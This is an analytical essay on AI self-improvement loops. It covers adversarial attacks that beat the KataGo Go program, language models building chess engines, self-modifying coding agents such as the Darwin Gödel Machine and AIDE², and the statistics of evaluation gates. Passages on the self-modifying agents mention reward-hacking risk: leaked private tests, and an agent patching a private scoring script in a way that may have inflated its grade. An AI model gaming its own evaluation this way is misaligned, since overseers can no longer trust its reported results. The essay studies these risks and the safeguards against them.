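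The models of 2026 strengthen both halves of that verdict. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One model doing all this is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that AI gains breadth by slowly accumulating parts, or with his estimate that AI as broad as the world economy might be centuries away at past rates of progress. But the breadth came from human writing, enormous computing power and years of work, much as he would have expected. No laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others, either, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Lee's comparison were only two points apart. AlphaGo Zero was therefore misleading about whether AI could skip human knowledge, but a better guide to how far a simple design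 could go.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to odd play

Even in Go, a program can be superhuman and still be easier to beat than people expected. Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The attacking program could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it couldn't see or change the weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play a program uses its own network to predict both sides' moves. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against an earlier, weaker version and switched to stronger ones as it began to win.

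The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's own. It claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered in the area that KataGo evaluated as its own territory. KataGo then passed, apparently because it evaluated the game as won. The attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, the scattered stones meant that KataGo's territory didn't count.

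Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker against the modified program. The new attacker exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large group of stones that closed into a loop, then captured the whole group, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. Even when KataGo searched with 4,096 simulations per move, at which the researchers estimated it to be much stronger than any human player, it lost 95.7% of its games. With ten million, the version without the block on passing still lost 72%. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

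The attackers are bad at Go. Amateurs beat them.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker too. The researchers then trained another, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. The win rates had fallen, so the extra training probably made attacks harder, but it protected KataGo better against the attacks it had trained on than against new ones that used the same weakness.

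### Why self-play can hide a weakness

A program in self-play learns only from positions that its own style of play produces. If neither side tries to build and capture a loop of stones, the program never sees the tactic and isn't corrected for handling it badly. Self-play removes the weaknesses it comes across, because a version that stumbles on a winning trick will repeat it until the other side learns an answer. The remaining weaknesses are ones a sensible player would rarely look for. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy no opponent can exploit, but Wang and colleagues' results show that actual training can stop well short of that.

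Elo ratings also hide the problem. Elo gives each player one number, which works only if strength is roughly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no set of ratings can fit all the results. Suppose that KataGo is rated 1,000 points above an amateur who can beat the attacker. The Elo formula then implies that KataGo should score at least 99.7% against the attacker, but it loses nearly every game.

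Any loop that picks the next version by matching it against the current one can miss a blind spot that both versions share, because their games will never expose it. The candidate's win is evidence that it is better against opponents like the incumbent, but much weaker evidence that it is better against unfamiliar ones. Passing human level doesn't solve this problem, since KataGo was already far beyond that level when the attackers found its weakness.

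### Playing chess and building chess engines

General-purpose models allow a different comparison, because the same model can play chess and write a program that plays it. For a long time they played badly. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models struggled to finish a game or to beat a weak opponent consistently. In July 2026, *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis Claude wrote from a public leaderboard's results, put the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149 Elo, about the level of a novice or casual player. Grandmasters range from about 2500 to 2850. The analysis attributed the weak play to a poor grasp of the board. When Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%.

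"Novice" is now out of date, and it may have been too harsh even then. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a separate leaderboard from ChessBenchLLM, puts the same Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 1825 or 2040, depending on how much the model reasons before it moves. These figures are rough conversions from the rating scale of the chess website Lichess to that of FIDE, the international chess federation. Part of the gap may come from the rules. ChessBenchLLM shows the model a diagram of the board and allows one retry after an illegal move. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempt was legal 99.7% of the time, but over 50 moves that still leaves a 14% chance of at least one illegal attempt, which would lose the game under stricter rules.

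Newer models do somewhat better. In November 2026 the top general-purpose model on that leaderboard was a version of Google's Gemini 4, with an estimated FIDE rating of 2132, though from only 13 games. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 1763 after 61 games, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 1652 after 11. Human club players, some of them strong, have ratings in this range. According to the leaderboard, the models would probably do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

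By the middle of the year, models could already build chess engines that played much better than the models themselves. Acher and Jézéquel gave their agents no chess knowledge or design advice, only error reports and requests such as to improve the rating. The agents produced 34 engines, and the best reached 1900 to 2100 Elo. ChessBenchLLM rates GPT-5.4, one of the models used, at 1148 as a player on the Lichess scale. The two rating scales aren't interchangeable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

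The results were stronger when a person directed and tested the work. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes an engine built in about a week. Claude wrote the code and suggested most of the techniques, while Hogarth set goals, ran the training and the test games, and dropped changes that did not help. Hogarth estimated Sable's strength at about 3200 on a scale for computer programs, based on matches against engines with known ratings.

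Coda, which Adam Twiss built with Claude, is stronger still. According to one member of the forum thread *CODA now has a released page* (Grant, 2026), Claude searched the source code of other engines for ideas and reimplemented them. Twiss and Claude then tested the ideas one at a time, keeping or rejecting each. In July 2026 Ed Schröder, another member, ran 3,600 games between Coda and ten engines in a pool rated 3578. Coda scored 63.4%, and Schröder put its rating at 3700, though the Elo formula gives about 3670. Ratings from games between programs aren't directly comparable with human ones, but engines at this level are far stronger than any human player.

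Skill at a task is separate from skill at building systems for it, and an AI can be far better at one than the other. A model that plays chess like a club player, or worse, can help build an engine that no person can beat. It must be able to write a search, train a network that scores positions, and use test games to find out whether a change helped, but it doesn't need to find the best move in a position. The finished engine examines a vast number of positions before each move, which the model can't do by itself. The world's strongest chess engine, in turn, can't write code.

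This removes one possible objection to the argument about self-improvement, because an AI system doesn't have to be better than people at something before it can help to produce a system that is. In Chalmers's terms, a gain in the capacity to build could bring gains in capacities that the builder lacks, provided that the builder has a reliable way to tell which attempts are better, such as playing games in chess.

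Coda is not evidence of superhuman engine building, though, because a builder should be compared with other builders, and people had already written engines in the same class. Grant calls Coda a derivative of some 40 of them. Twiss replied that ideas are free to use and that Coda contains original work, but also said that an audit had found some adapted code and a few small tables that needed to be re-derived or better credited. Grant maintains that reworking someone else's engine can produce a derived work even without line-by-line copying. Whoever is right about the licences, Claude drew on decades of published chess programming. Another forum member doubted that engines made this way would overtake the best existing ones without a new idea.

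Coda's development was a copy-modify-evaluate loop, but it was not recursive. Each version played better chess, but this did not make Claude, which wrote the next version, any better at programming. In the thread where Hogarth announced Sable, Colin Jenkins described an experiment that comes a little closer to recursion. He gives a model the leading engine in a small collection and asks it to write a stronger one. If the new engine takes the lead, the next model starts from it. He plans to continue until the current models stop making progress, and then to see whether newer ones can improve the engine further.

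## How an AI system changes its own code and keeps the better version

Claude improved the chess engine Coda over many rounds, but this did not improve Claude itself. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built loops that revise a coding agent, which is a language model with a harness that lets it read, write and run code. The agent can edit a copy of its own code, and if the copy is better, it can take over the work. The systems differ in which versions they keep, which parts of the process they leave fixed, and how much compute each version may use.

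### What the system can change

The easiest part to change is the prompt, the text of instructions that the model receives, followed by the rest of the harness. The weights and the training recipe, the data and procedure that produce the model, are harder to change. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changes to the harness are usually faster and easier to undo, while changes to the model take longer but make gains more stable across tasks.

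The best-known systems in which an agent rewrites its own code don't change the underlying model, though many researchers do train models on the models' own output. An early example is STOP, from 2024, which *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) summarises. STOP's improver is a program that uses a language model to make other programs score higher, and the experimenters gave it its own code to improve. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the model but fell with weaker models, so this kind of loop can lower performance if the improver isn't good enough.

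The Darwin Gödel Machine and the three later systems described below also keep their models fixed. They therefore improve how a model is used, and the model's own ability limits how large that improvement can be.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The run starts with one simple coding agent. It has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files, which can only display or overwrite a whole file at a time. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and every round begins by picking a parent from the archive at random. The odds depend on each agent's weight:

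weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here *α* is the share of benchmark tasks the agent has solved, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine such children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20% of the tasks. Better agents are picked more often, but any agent without a perfect score can still be picked.

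Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the attempted solution and the results of the benchmark's private tests. o1 is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability rather than a fix for that task, and it writes the proposal as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code, which produces a child.

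Showing o1 the private tests was a risk, because a child could score well by having the answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, those 60 tasks cost about $350. The child attempts another 140 only if it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two.

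The last step is to store the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Without that ability, it could not produce children of its own. It doesn't have to perform better than its parent or anything else in the archive. In the SWE-bench run, 51% of the children ran and could still edit code.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained, and from which parts

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested it, up from 20%. They ran a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python. They also repeated the experiments with parts of the system removed:

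| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks and the best agent solved 30.7%. The starting agent scored about the same on the full set as on the 50 tasks, but the best agent scored seven points lower, as one would expect when the 50 tasks were also used to choose it. The gain is still large, and the best agent did far better than Aider, a coding agent that people had spent over a year developing with Polyglot as a test.

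In the row without self-modification, the starting agent makes all the changes. The archive still grows and the children still improve, but they never do the editing. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, against 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement required no recursion. The remaining 11 points are harder to interpret because the full system cost about $22,000 and the version without self-modification about $10,000, even though both ran for the same number of rounds. Some of the 11-point gap may come from using agents that were more expensive to run.

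Some of the code changes fixed basic weaknesses in the original agent, such as its inability to view part of a file or replace a single passage. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had another model choose the best attempt, which raises the score partly by using more computation on each answer.

To test whether the changes helped only one model, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the best agent's harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks there, compared with 19% in the starting harness. On Polyglot, however, swapping in two Claude models gave gains of only about one percentage point. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, rising from 20% to 24.5%. Some of the improvement therefore carried over from one benchmark to another, but the amount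 varied a great deal.

### Why weaker versions are worth keeping

In the simple version of the argument, a system keeps a changed copy of itself only if the copy does better than the original. The nearest match in the table is the version that always picks the best-scoring parent, which ended about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

Some useful changes lower the score at first. For example, an agent that gets a more precise editing tool but still follows a workflow designed for the old one may do worse until a later change adapts the workflow. A system that had discarded this version would never reach that later change. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Samuel dealt with the same problem by deliberately disrupting his checkers program's scoring formula. An archive is less disruptive, because the system can explore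 a weak version while keeping the strong ones.

It also allows several attempts at the same idea. Two agents can both add a better editing tool and get very different results, depending on how each one writes it.

Another reason the version without an archive does badly is that it replaces each agent with its latest working child, even if the child is worse, so one poor change handicaps every later version. Its result shows that a system needs a way to return to earlier versions, but not that it has to keep all of them.

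### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

If weak agents can have strong descendants, an agent's own score may be a poor guide to which agent should be the next parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, built a system that instead rates each agent by the fraction of tests passed, counting all the tests taken by the agent and its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 each, so the family passes 78 of 180 tests, or 43%. Agent B solves only 27, but its two children solve 33 each, so its family passes 93 of 180, or 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its family's record makes plausible, and the agent with the highest draw produces the next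 child. This keeps the system from relying too much on families with few tests.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on completed runs. They compared each measure with the best score that an agent's descendants went on to achieve. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of the family measure, so that its results weren't used to predict its own best score. On SWE-bench, when estimates based on more tests were given more weight, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.78 for the family measure. When all estimates were weighted equally, the correlations were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.51. On Polyglot, the family measure was clearly better with either weighting.

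The weak correlation also casts doubt on the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that a better coder is better at improving its own code. If that were nearly true, an agent's score should be a good predictor of how well its descendants do.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same decisions if it knew exactly the expected score of the best agent that will eventually descend from a given one. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The actual system only estimates this score, using the family pass rate, so it has no such guarantee.

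The Huxley-Gödel Machine also changes how agents are tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one agent on one task at a time and chooses after each test whether to test again or create a new agent. With the same starting agent, the same models and 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%. The difference is only two tasks, which is weak evidence that either search is better. The difference in computing was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

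A longer run, with 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 tasks, provides the best evidence that the gains are real. The winning agent solved 61.4% of the tasks, up from 53.2% for the starting agent. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same model. So the search added about five points on unseen tasks and produced an agent roughly as good as the human-designed one.

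### Hyperagents: making the editing procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can rewrite its tools and workflow but not the step in which o1 reads the logs and proposes what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies that step as a bottleneck. It also makes the system's self-improvement depend on programming skill. Modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at modifying itself, but one that learned to write better poetry would not.

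A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the benchmark's tasks, such as reviewing a research paper. The meta agent receives the program's code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and may change anything in the program, including itself. The first version of each part is deliberately simple. The rest follows the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system keeps versions in an archive and picks parents from it at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.

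The hyperagents gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, though nobody had tailored them to coding. They also improved at reviewing papers and designing reward functions for simulated robots, and the gains held on unseen test tasks. Among other things, they gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had helped, neither of which is specific to one subject. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics experiments to the grading of olympiad mathematics, where they could still produce improved task agents. Nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent. Skill at reviewing papers can't explain this result, so it is better evidence of learning how to improve than a rising score on one benchmark.

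Much still stays fixed, including the model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not show that the improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

### AIDE²: a research agent as the thing to improve

Coding benchmarks measure only part of what AI research requires. The company Weco AI applied the loop to an agent that does a larger part of that research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which consists of one search inside another.

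In the inner loop, a research agent receives a task, some existing code and a dollar budget that covers model use and running its solutions. It proposes a change to the code, runs it, sees a score, and repeats until it has spent the budget. It then submits one solution. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, finding good approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems, or improving the harnesses of other agents.

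In the outer loop, an outer agent tries to improve the research agent's own code. It reads the earlier versions and their results, then rewrites the best-scoring version so far. The new version works through all the inner tasks, and its grade is the average score of the solutions it submits. If that grade is higher than the previous best, the new version replaces the old one.

The two loops use different scores. The research agent sees only a public score while it works, and its grade comes from private data that it never sees. Fitting solutions to the public score alone therefore doesn't raise the grade, which removes one easy route to reward hacking. The separation made a practical difference. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected candidates that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

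The main run took eight days. The outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them replaced the current version. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had spent two years developing, got 0.749 under the same conditions. Two other complete runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, so the loop works repeatedly but not at a dependable rate. A rewrite could also be accepted by luck, since grades vary from run to run.

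Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But in the main run's copy-modify-evaluate loop, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, and that agent never changed. In a separate experiment, they let one of the discovered agents do the rewriting, but the results were inconclusive.

### Results on held-out benchmarks

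Versions survived based on their grade, so the grade alone can't show that the final agent is better in general. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran four agents on four benchmarks that weren't used for selection. The figures after the ± sign are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Incumbent after step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimisation problems) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
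| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (core of a weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests, which is strong evidence that the loop found improvements that also work outside its own tasks. The results against the human-engineered agent were more mixed. On ALE-Bench, the final agent was far ahead of it, but the human-engineered agent did no better on that test than the pared-down agent the run started from. The two were level on FML-Bench, and the final agent led by about one standard error on MLE-Bench.

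The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks resembled the weather task. Both discovered agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the human-engineered one each found something comparable in at most one. However, this is only one task, and much of the gap reflects how reliably each agent found one particular solution.

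The two rewrites accepted after step 47 raised the grade further, but outside the selection tasks they clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

### What the accepted changes did

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution so far, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent sorts its solutions into five strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite. It usually continues with the strategy that has the highest average result, after adding a bonus for strategies it has rarely tried. AlphaGo Zero's search added a similar bonus for moves it had rarely visited. After every five steps, the agent also tries to improve its best solution with a different strategy, so that it can get out of a dead end without starting over.

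Other changes dealt with memory. The starting agent put its entire history into the prompts it used to write and improve solutions, so the prompts grew until some runs exceeded the model's input limit and stopped. The final agent instead used a short summary of recent attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts had crashed, it also included the most common error messages, up to three. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so runs limited by money could make more attempts.

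A third group of changes was meant to make results more trustworthy, with uneven success. One was a reminder in the prompt that the final score comes from unseen data. Another was a rule against choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores, but a replay of the held-out runs showed that it had never changed the agent's choice. The final agent's code also includes a patch that stops one task's private scoring script from crashing when a single test case fails. The patch fixed a real fault, but it could also have raised the agent's grade without improving its research. The held-out benchmarks are therefore more reliable evidence than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

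None of these ideas is new to computer science. The rule for choosing between strategies comes from a 2002 paper, and many of the rejected proposals were also versions of known methods, such as separate populations that exchange members. Running the loop showed which ideas helped this agent, but Srikanth and colleagues still can't say which parts of the final code matter and which are leftovers.

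The harness can matter as much as the model. In a further test on ALE-Bench with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash, the cheap model used during the search, scored 1858 with the final agent's harness, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference with Fable 5.

### The equal-budget objection

A loop that tests many harnesses uses a lot of computing power. A simpler way to use that power is to make more attempts at each problem. If the simpler method does as well, a rising score is no evidence that the agent's design has improved. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

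They gave every method five attempts per task and ran each with three models. One method made five independent attempts and picked the best. Another made one attempt and revised it four times. The third, harness evolution, ran the agent on all the tasks, had the model study the failures and rewrite the harness, and repeated this for five rounds.

When the model had to judge its own work, a single attempt with the original harness averaged 68.2%. Picking the best of five independent attempts raised the average to 72.3%, while harness evolution lowered it to 67.4%. When the benchmark's own tests were available to check answers, picking from five attempts reached 82% and harness evolution 69.7%.

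The second comparison makes repeated attempts look more useful than they are in practice, because someone with a new problem rarely has the answer key. It also leaves out that a better harness, once found, can help with every later task without further search. But that is only true if the harness works on new tasks, and here it did no better than the original. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34, the average was 63.2% both before and after.

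*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in text form. With equal budgets, the evolved harness succeeded on 65.7% of tasks and the original on 64.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the evolved harness did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

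These results are a strong reason not to assume that a self-modifying agent's gains come from a better design. This is especially true for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose best agents cost more to run than the original and which learned, among other things, to make several attempts. But the results don't show that harness evolution never works. Five rounds is a short search, and *Evo-Bench* (2026) found that harnesses kept improving when the search grew from 10 rounds to 20. The improver's ability also matters. In the Terminal-Bench experiments, each model, even the small GPT-5.4 mini, had to diagnose and rewrite its own harness. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) concludes that more rounds and more testing help only if the improver can diagnose failures well enough to propose good candidates.

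How much a model gains from rewriting its harness also depends on the task. A minimal harness is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, so a better one can add little. Wang, Zhu and colleagues then tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the player has to work out. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of moves, even though it started with a well-engineered harness. The model wrote tools for exploring the games and keeping track of them. It improved the harness for one game at a time, so the result doesn't show that the new harness would help elsewhere.

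### What AIDE²'s fixed budgets answer

The design of AIDE² addresses much of the objection. Every candidate had the same dollar budget for each task, covering both the model and the running of its solutions, so no candidate could raise its grade simply by spending more. Three of the four held-out benchmarks also had a dollar limit, and the fourth, FML-Bench, had a limit on steps. With the same budget, the final agent got better results than the starting agent, which already revised its solutions repeatedly instead of making a single attempt. Repeated revision is one of the simple methods that did well on Terminal-Bench.

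The size of the gain on ALE-Bench is also hard to explain by higher spending. At $5 per run, the changes to the harness added about 250 points. Raising the final agent's budget to $20 and tripling its time limit added only 68 more. The comparison isn't exact, because the starting agent might have gained more from the extra money.

The fixed budgets do not include the cost of the search. Testing a hundred agents on a whole set of tasks for eight days is expensive, and someone with a single problem to solve would probably do better to spend the money on that problem. The search is worth its cost only if people use the resulting agent often enough, on tasks where the gains hold. Srikanth and colleagues did not compare the final agent with several independent runs of the starting agent that shared one budget, which would have been the closest match to the method that did best on Terminal-Bench.

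## How many trials it takes to tell a better version from a lucky one

AIDE²'s fixed budgets prevented a candidate from winning by using more resources, but a candidate could still win by luck. The same agent rarely gets the same score twice, even on the same tasks. A loop that keeps whichever version scores higher will therefore keep some versions that are no better and discard some that are better. How often it makes each mistake depends on how large the real gain is and how many trials the evaluator runs.

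### The size of the noise

The standard error is the typical distance between the average over a limited number of trials and the true average. People often require a gain of at least two standard errors before taking it seriously, because a change that does nothing appears to help by that much only about 2% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

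Suppose a changed chess engine is 2 Elo points stronger than the current version. By the Elo formula, its expected score per game is about 0.503 instead of 0.5. If 60% of the games end in draws, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.32, and the standard error after *n* games is 0.32/√*n*. The gain equals two standard errors when *n* is about 48,000. A test that requires a measured gain of at least two standard errors would still miss the improvement half the time at that point, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

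Larger gains take far fewer games to detect. With the same share of draws, a 20-point gain equals two standard errors after about 480 games. This makes early progress in a weak engine easy to measure. Acher and Jézéquel repeated one of their experiments on the engine whose home-made test had been furthest off, by 681 points. They gave the agent the same starting code and model, but the engine now played 14 games against two opponents of known strength after each round of changes. It improved to a rating of 1796, give or take 98. This is only one engine. Also, 14 games are too few to reliably detect a gain of less than about 200 points, so the same test would be little use for a strong engine.

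Benchmarks have the same problem. If an agent passes half its tasks, its measured pass rate after *n* tasks has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. The difference between two agents, tested independently, has a standard error √2 times as large. For a gain of 2 percentage points to equal two standard errors, each agent has to attempt 5,000 tasks. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing each candidate would cost about $29,000, more than the $22,000 spent on the machine's whole run.

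Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because tasks that both pass or both fail cancel out. If the versions get different results on only a tenth of the tasks, about 1,000 tasks are enough to detect the same gain.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate

In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the current one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games, or at least 221. A network exactly as strong as the current one wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it passes about 2% of the time. A network 20 Elo points stronger wins between 211 and 212 on average and passes about one time in five. One 35 points stronger passes about half the time.

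The gate therefore passed few useless networks, but it also rejected most small improvements. This probably did AlphaGo Zero little harm, because training continued from the latest weights even after a network failed. Small gains could add up until a later network was far enough ahead to pass. A loop that deletes every rejected candidate would lose four out of five 20-point gains.

### Fishtest, a loop run by people

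Stockfish's contributors look for gains much smaller than 20 points. They use Fishtest, a system that plays a changed version of the engine against the current one on computers lent by volunteers. This is a copy-modify-evaluate loop in which people make the changes.

Fishtest keeps playing games until the results favor one of two hypotheses strongly enough, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes the method, a form of the sequential probability ratio test. At the first stage, the hypotheses are that the change adds no points and that it adds 2. After each batch of games, the system calculates how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first, and takes the logarithm. The change passes if the logarithm reaches 2.94, which means 19 times more probable, and fails if it falls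 to −2.94.

These limits correspond to error rates of 5%. A contributor to the forum thread *Usage sprt / cutechess-cli* explained that a change at the lower value has a 5% chance of passing, one at the upper value has a 5% chance of failing, and one halfway between has an even chance of passing. By the standard approximation, a worthless change plays about 160,000 games on average before the test ends. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would need about 330,000. Harmful changes fail sooner, so the test saves the most games when most ideas are bad.

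The number of games needed varies a great deal, even among changes that pass. One change from August 2025 took 150,240 games to pass (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250802-1350*, 2025). Another, which made the engine about 3% faster without affecting how it chooses moves, passed the same test in 29,952 games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422*, 2026).

These tests use "normalised" Elo points, which measure a gain relative to how much results vary from game to game. Normalising keeps the length of a test from depending on how often games end in draws. The results of Stockfish's games vary so little that two normalised points can equal only about one ordinary Elo point.

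Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two stages for new contributors. A change that passes at a short time limit is tested again with more time for the engines to think. The first stage filters out most bad ideas with little computing time, and the second checks the changes that remain under conditions closer to serious use. The second stage is also stricter, with hypotheses of a 0.5-point and a 2.5-point gain, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Weaker engines have larger gains left to find, so their developers can use looser tests, such as one with hypotheses of 0 and 10 points.

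The two stages together are much more selective than either alone. A worthless change has a 5% chance of passing the first and, by the same approximation as before, about a 1.2% chance of passing the second, so its chance of passing both is about one in 1,700. A change worth 2 points at both time limits passes both stages about 77% of the time, but one worth 1 point passes both less than 10% of the time. Like AlphaGo Zero's gate, Fishtest rejects many real improvements near the limit of what it can detect.

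When the Stockfish team released Stockfish 15 in 2022, it reported that contributors had tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about one in 65. Their computers had played roughly a billion games in the previous year, or about five million for each change kept. The new version was 36 Elo points stronger than the last.

Luck can't explain most of those 200 changes. If all 13,000 had been worthless and had faced the two tests above, only about eight would have passed both. But the 200 changes gained an average of less than 0.2 points each, 36 in total, and the tests can't detect gains that small. The average may be low partly because some accepted changes only simplify the code. For these, the Chess Programming Wiki gives a different pair of hypotheses, a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25, so a contributor can remove code by showing that the engine plays about as well without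 it.

Playing more games reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025) records that in August 2025 a contributor removed some terms from Stockfish's search, which had been tuned on short games, because the engine had lost strength in very long ones. Any loop that screens its candidates with a quick test runs the same risk.

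### Patches written by language models

In 2025 the programmer Jost Triller used language models to propose changes to Stockfish. His scripts collected the proposals and ran a preliminary test on each, and he submitted the successful ones to Fishtest himself. He reported in the forum thread *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* that by 21 July a few of roughly 500 proposals had passed the short stage (he linked to three) and none had passed the long stage. On 6 August he reported that one had passed the long stage.

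The three passes at the short stage are weak evidence that those patches were improvements. If Triller's preliminary test also had a 5% error rate, about 25 of 500 worthless patches would pass it, and about one of those would then pass Fishtest's short stage by luck. Three is not many more than that. The long-stage pass is harder to explain as luck, because a worthless patch passes that stage only about 1.2% of the time.

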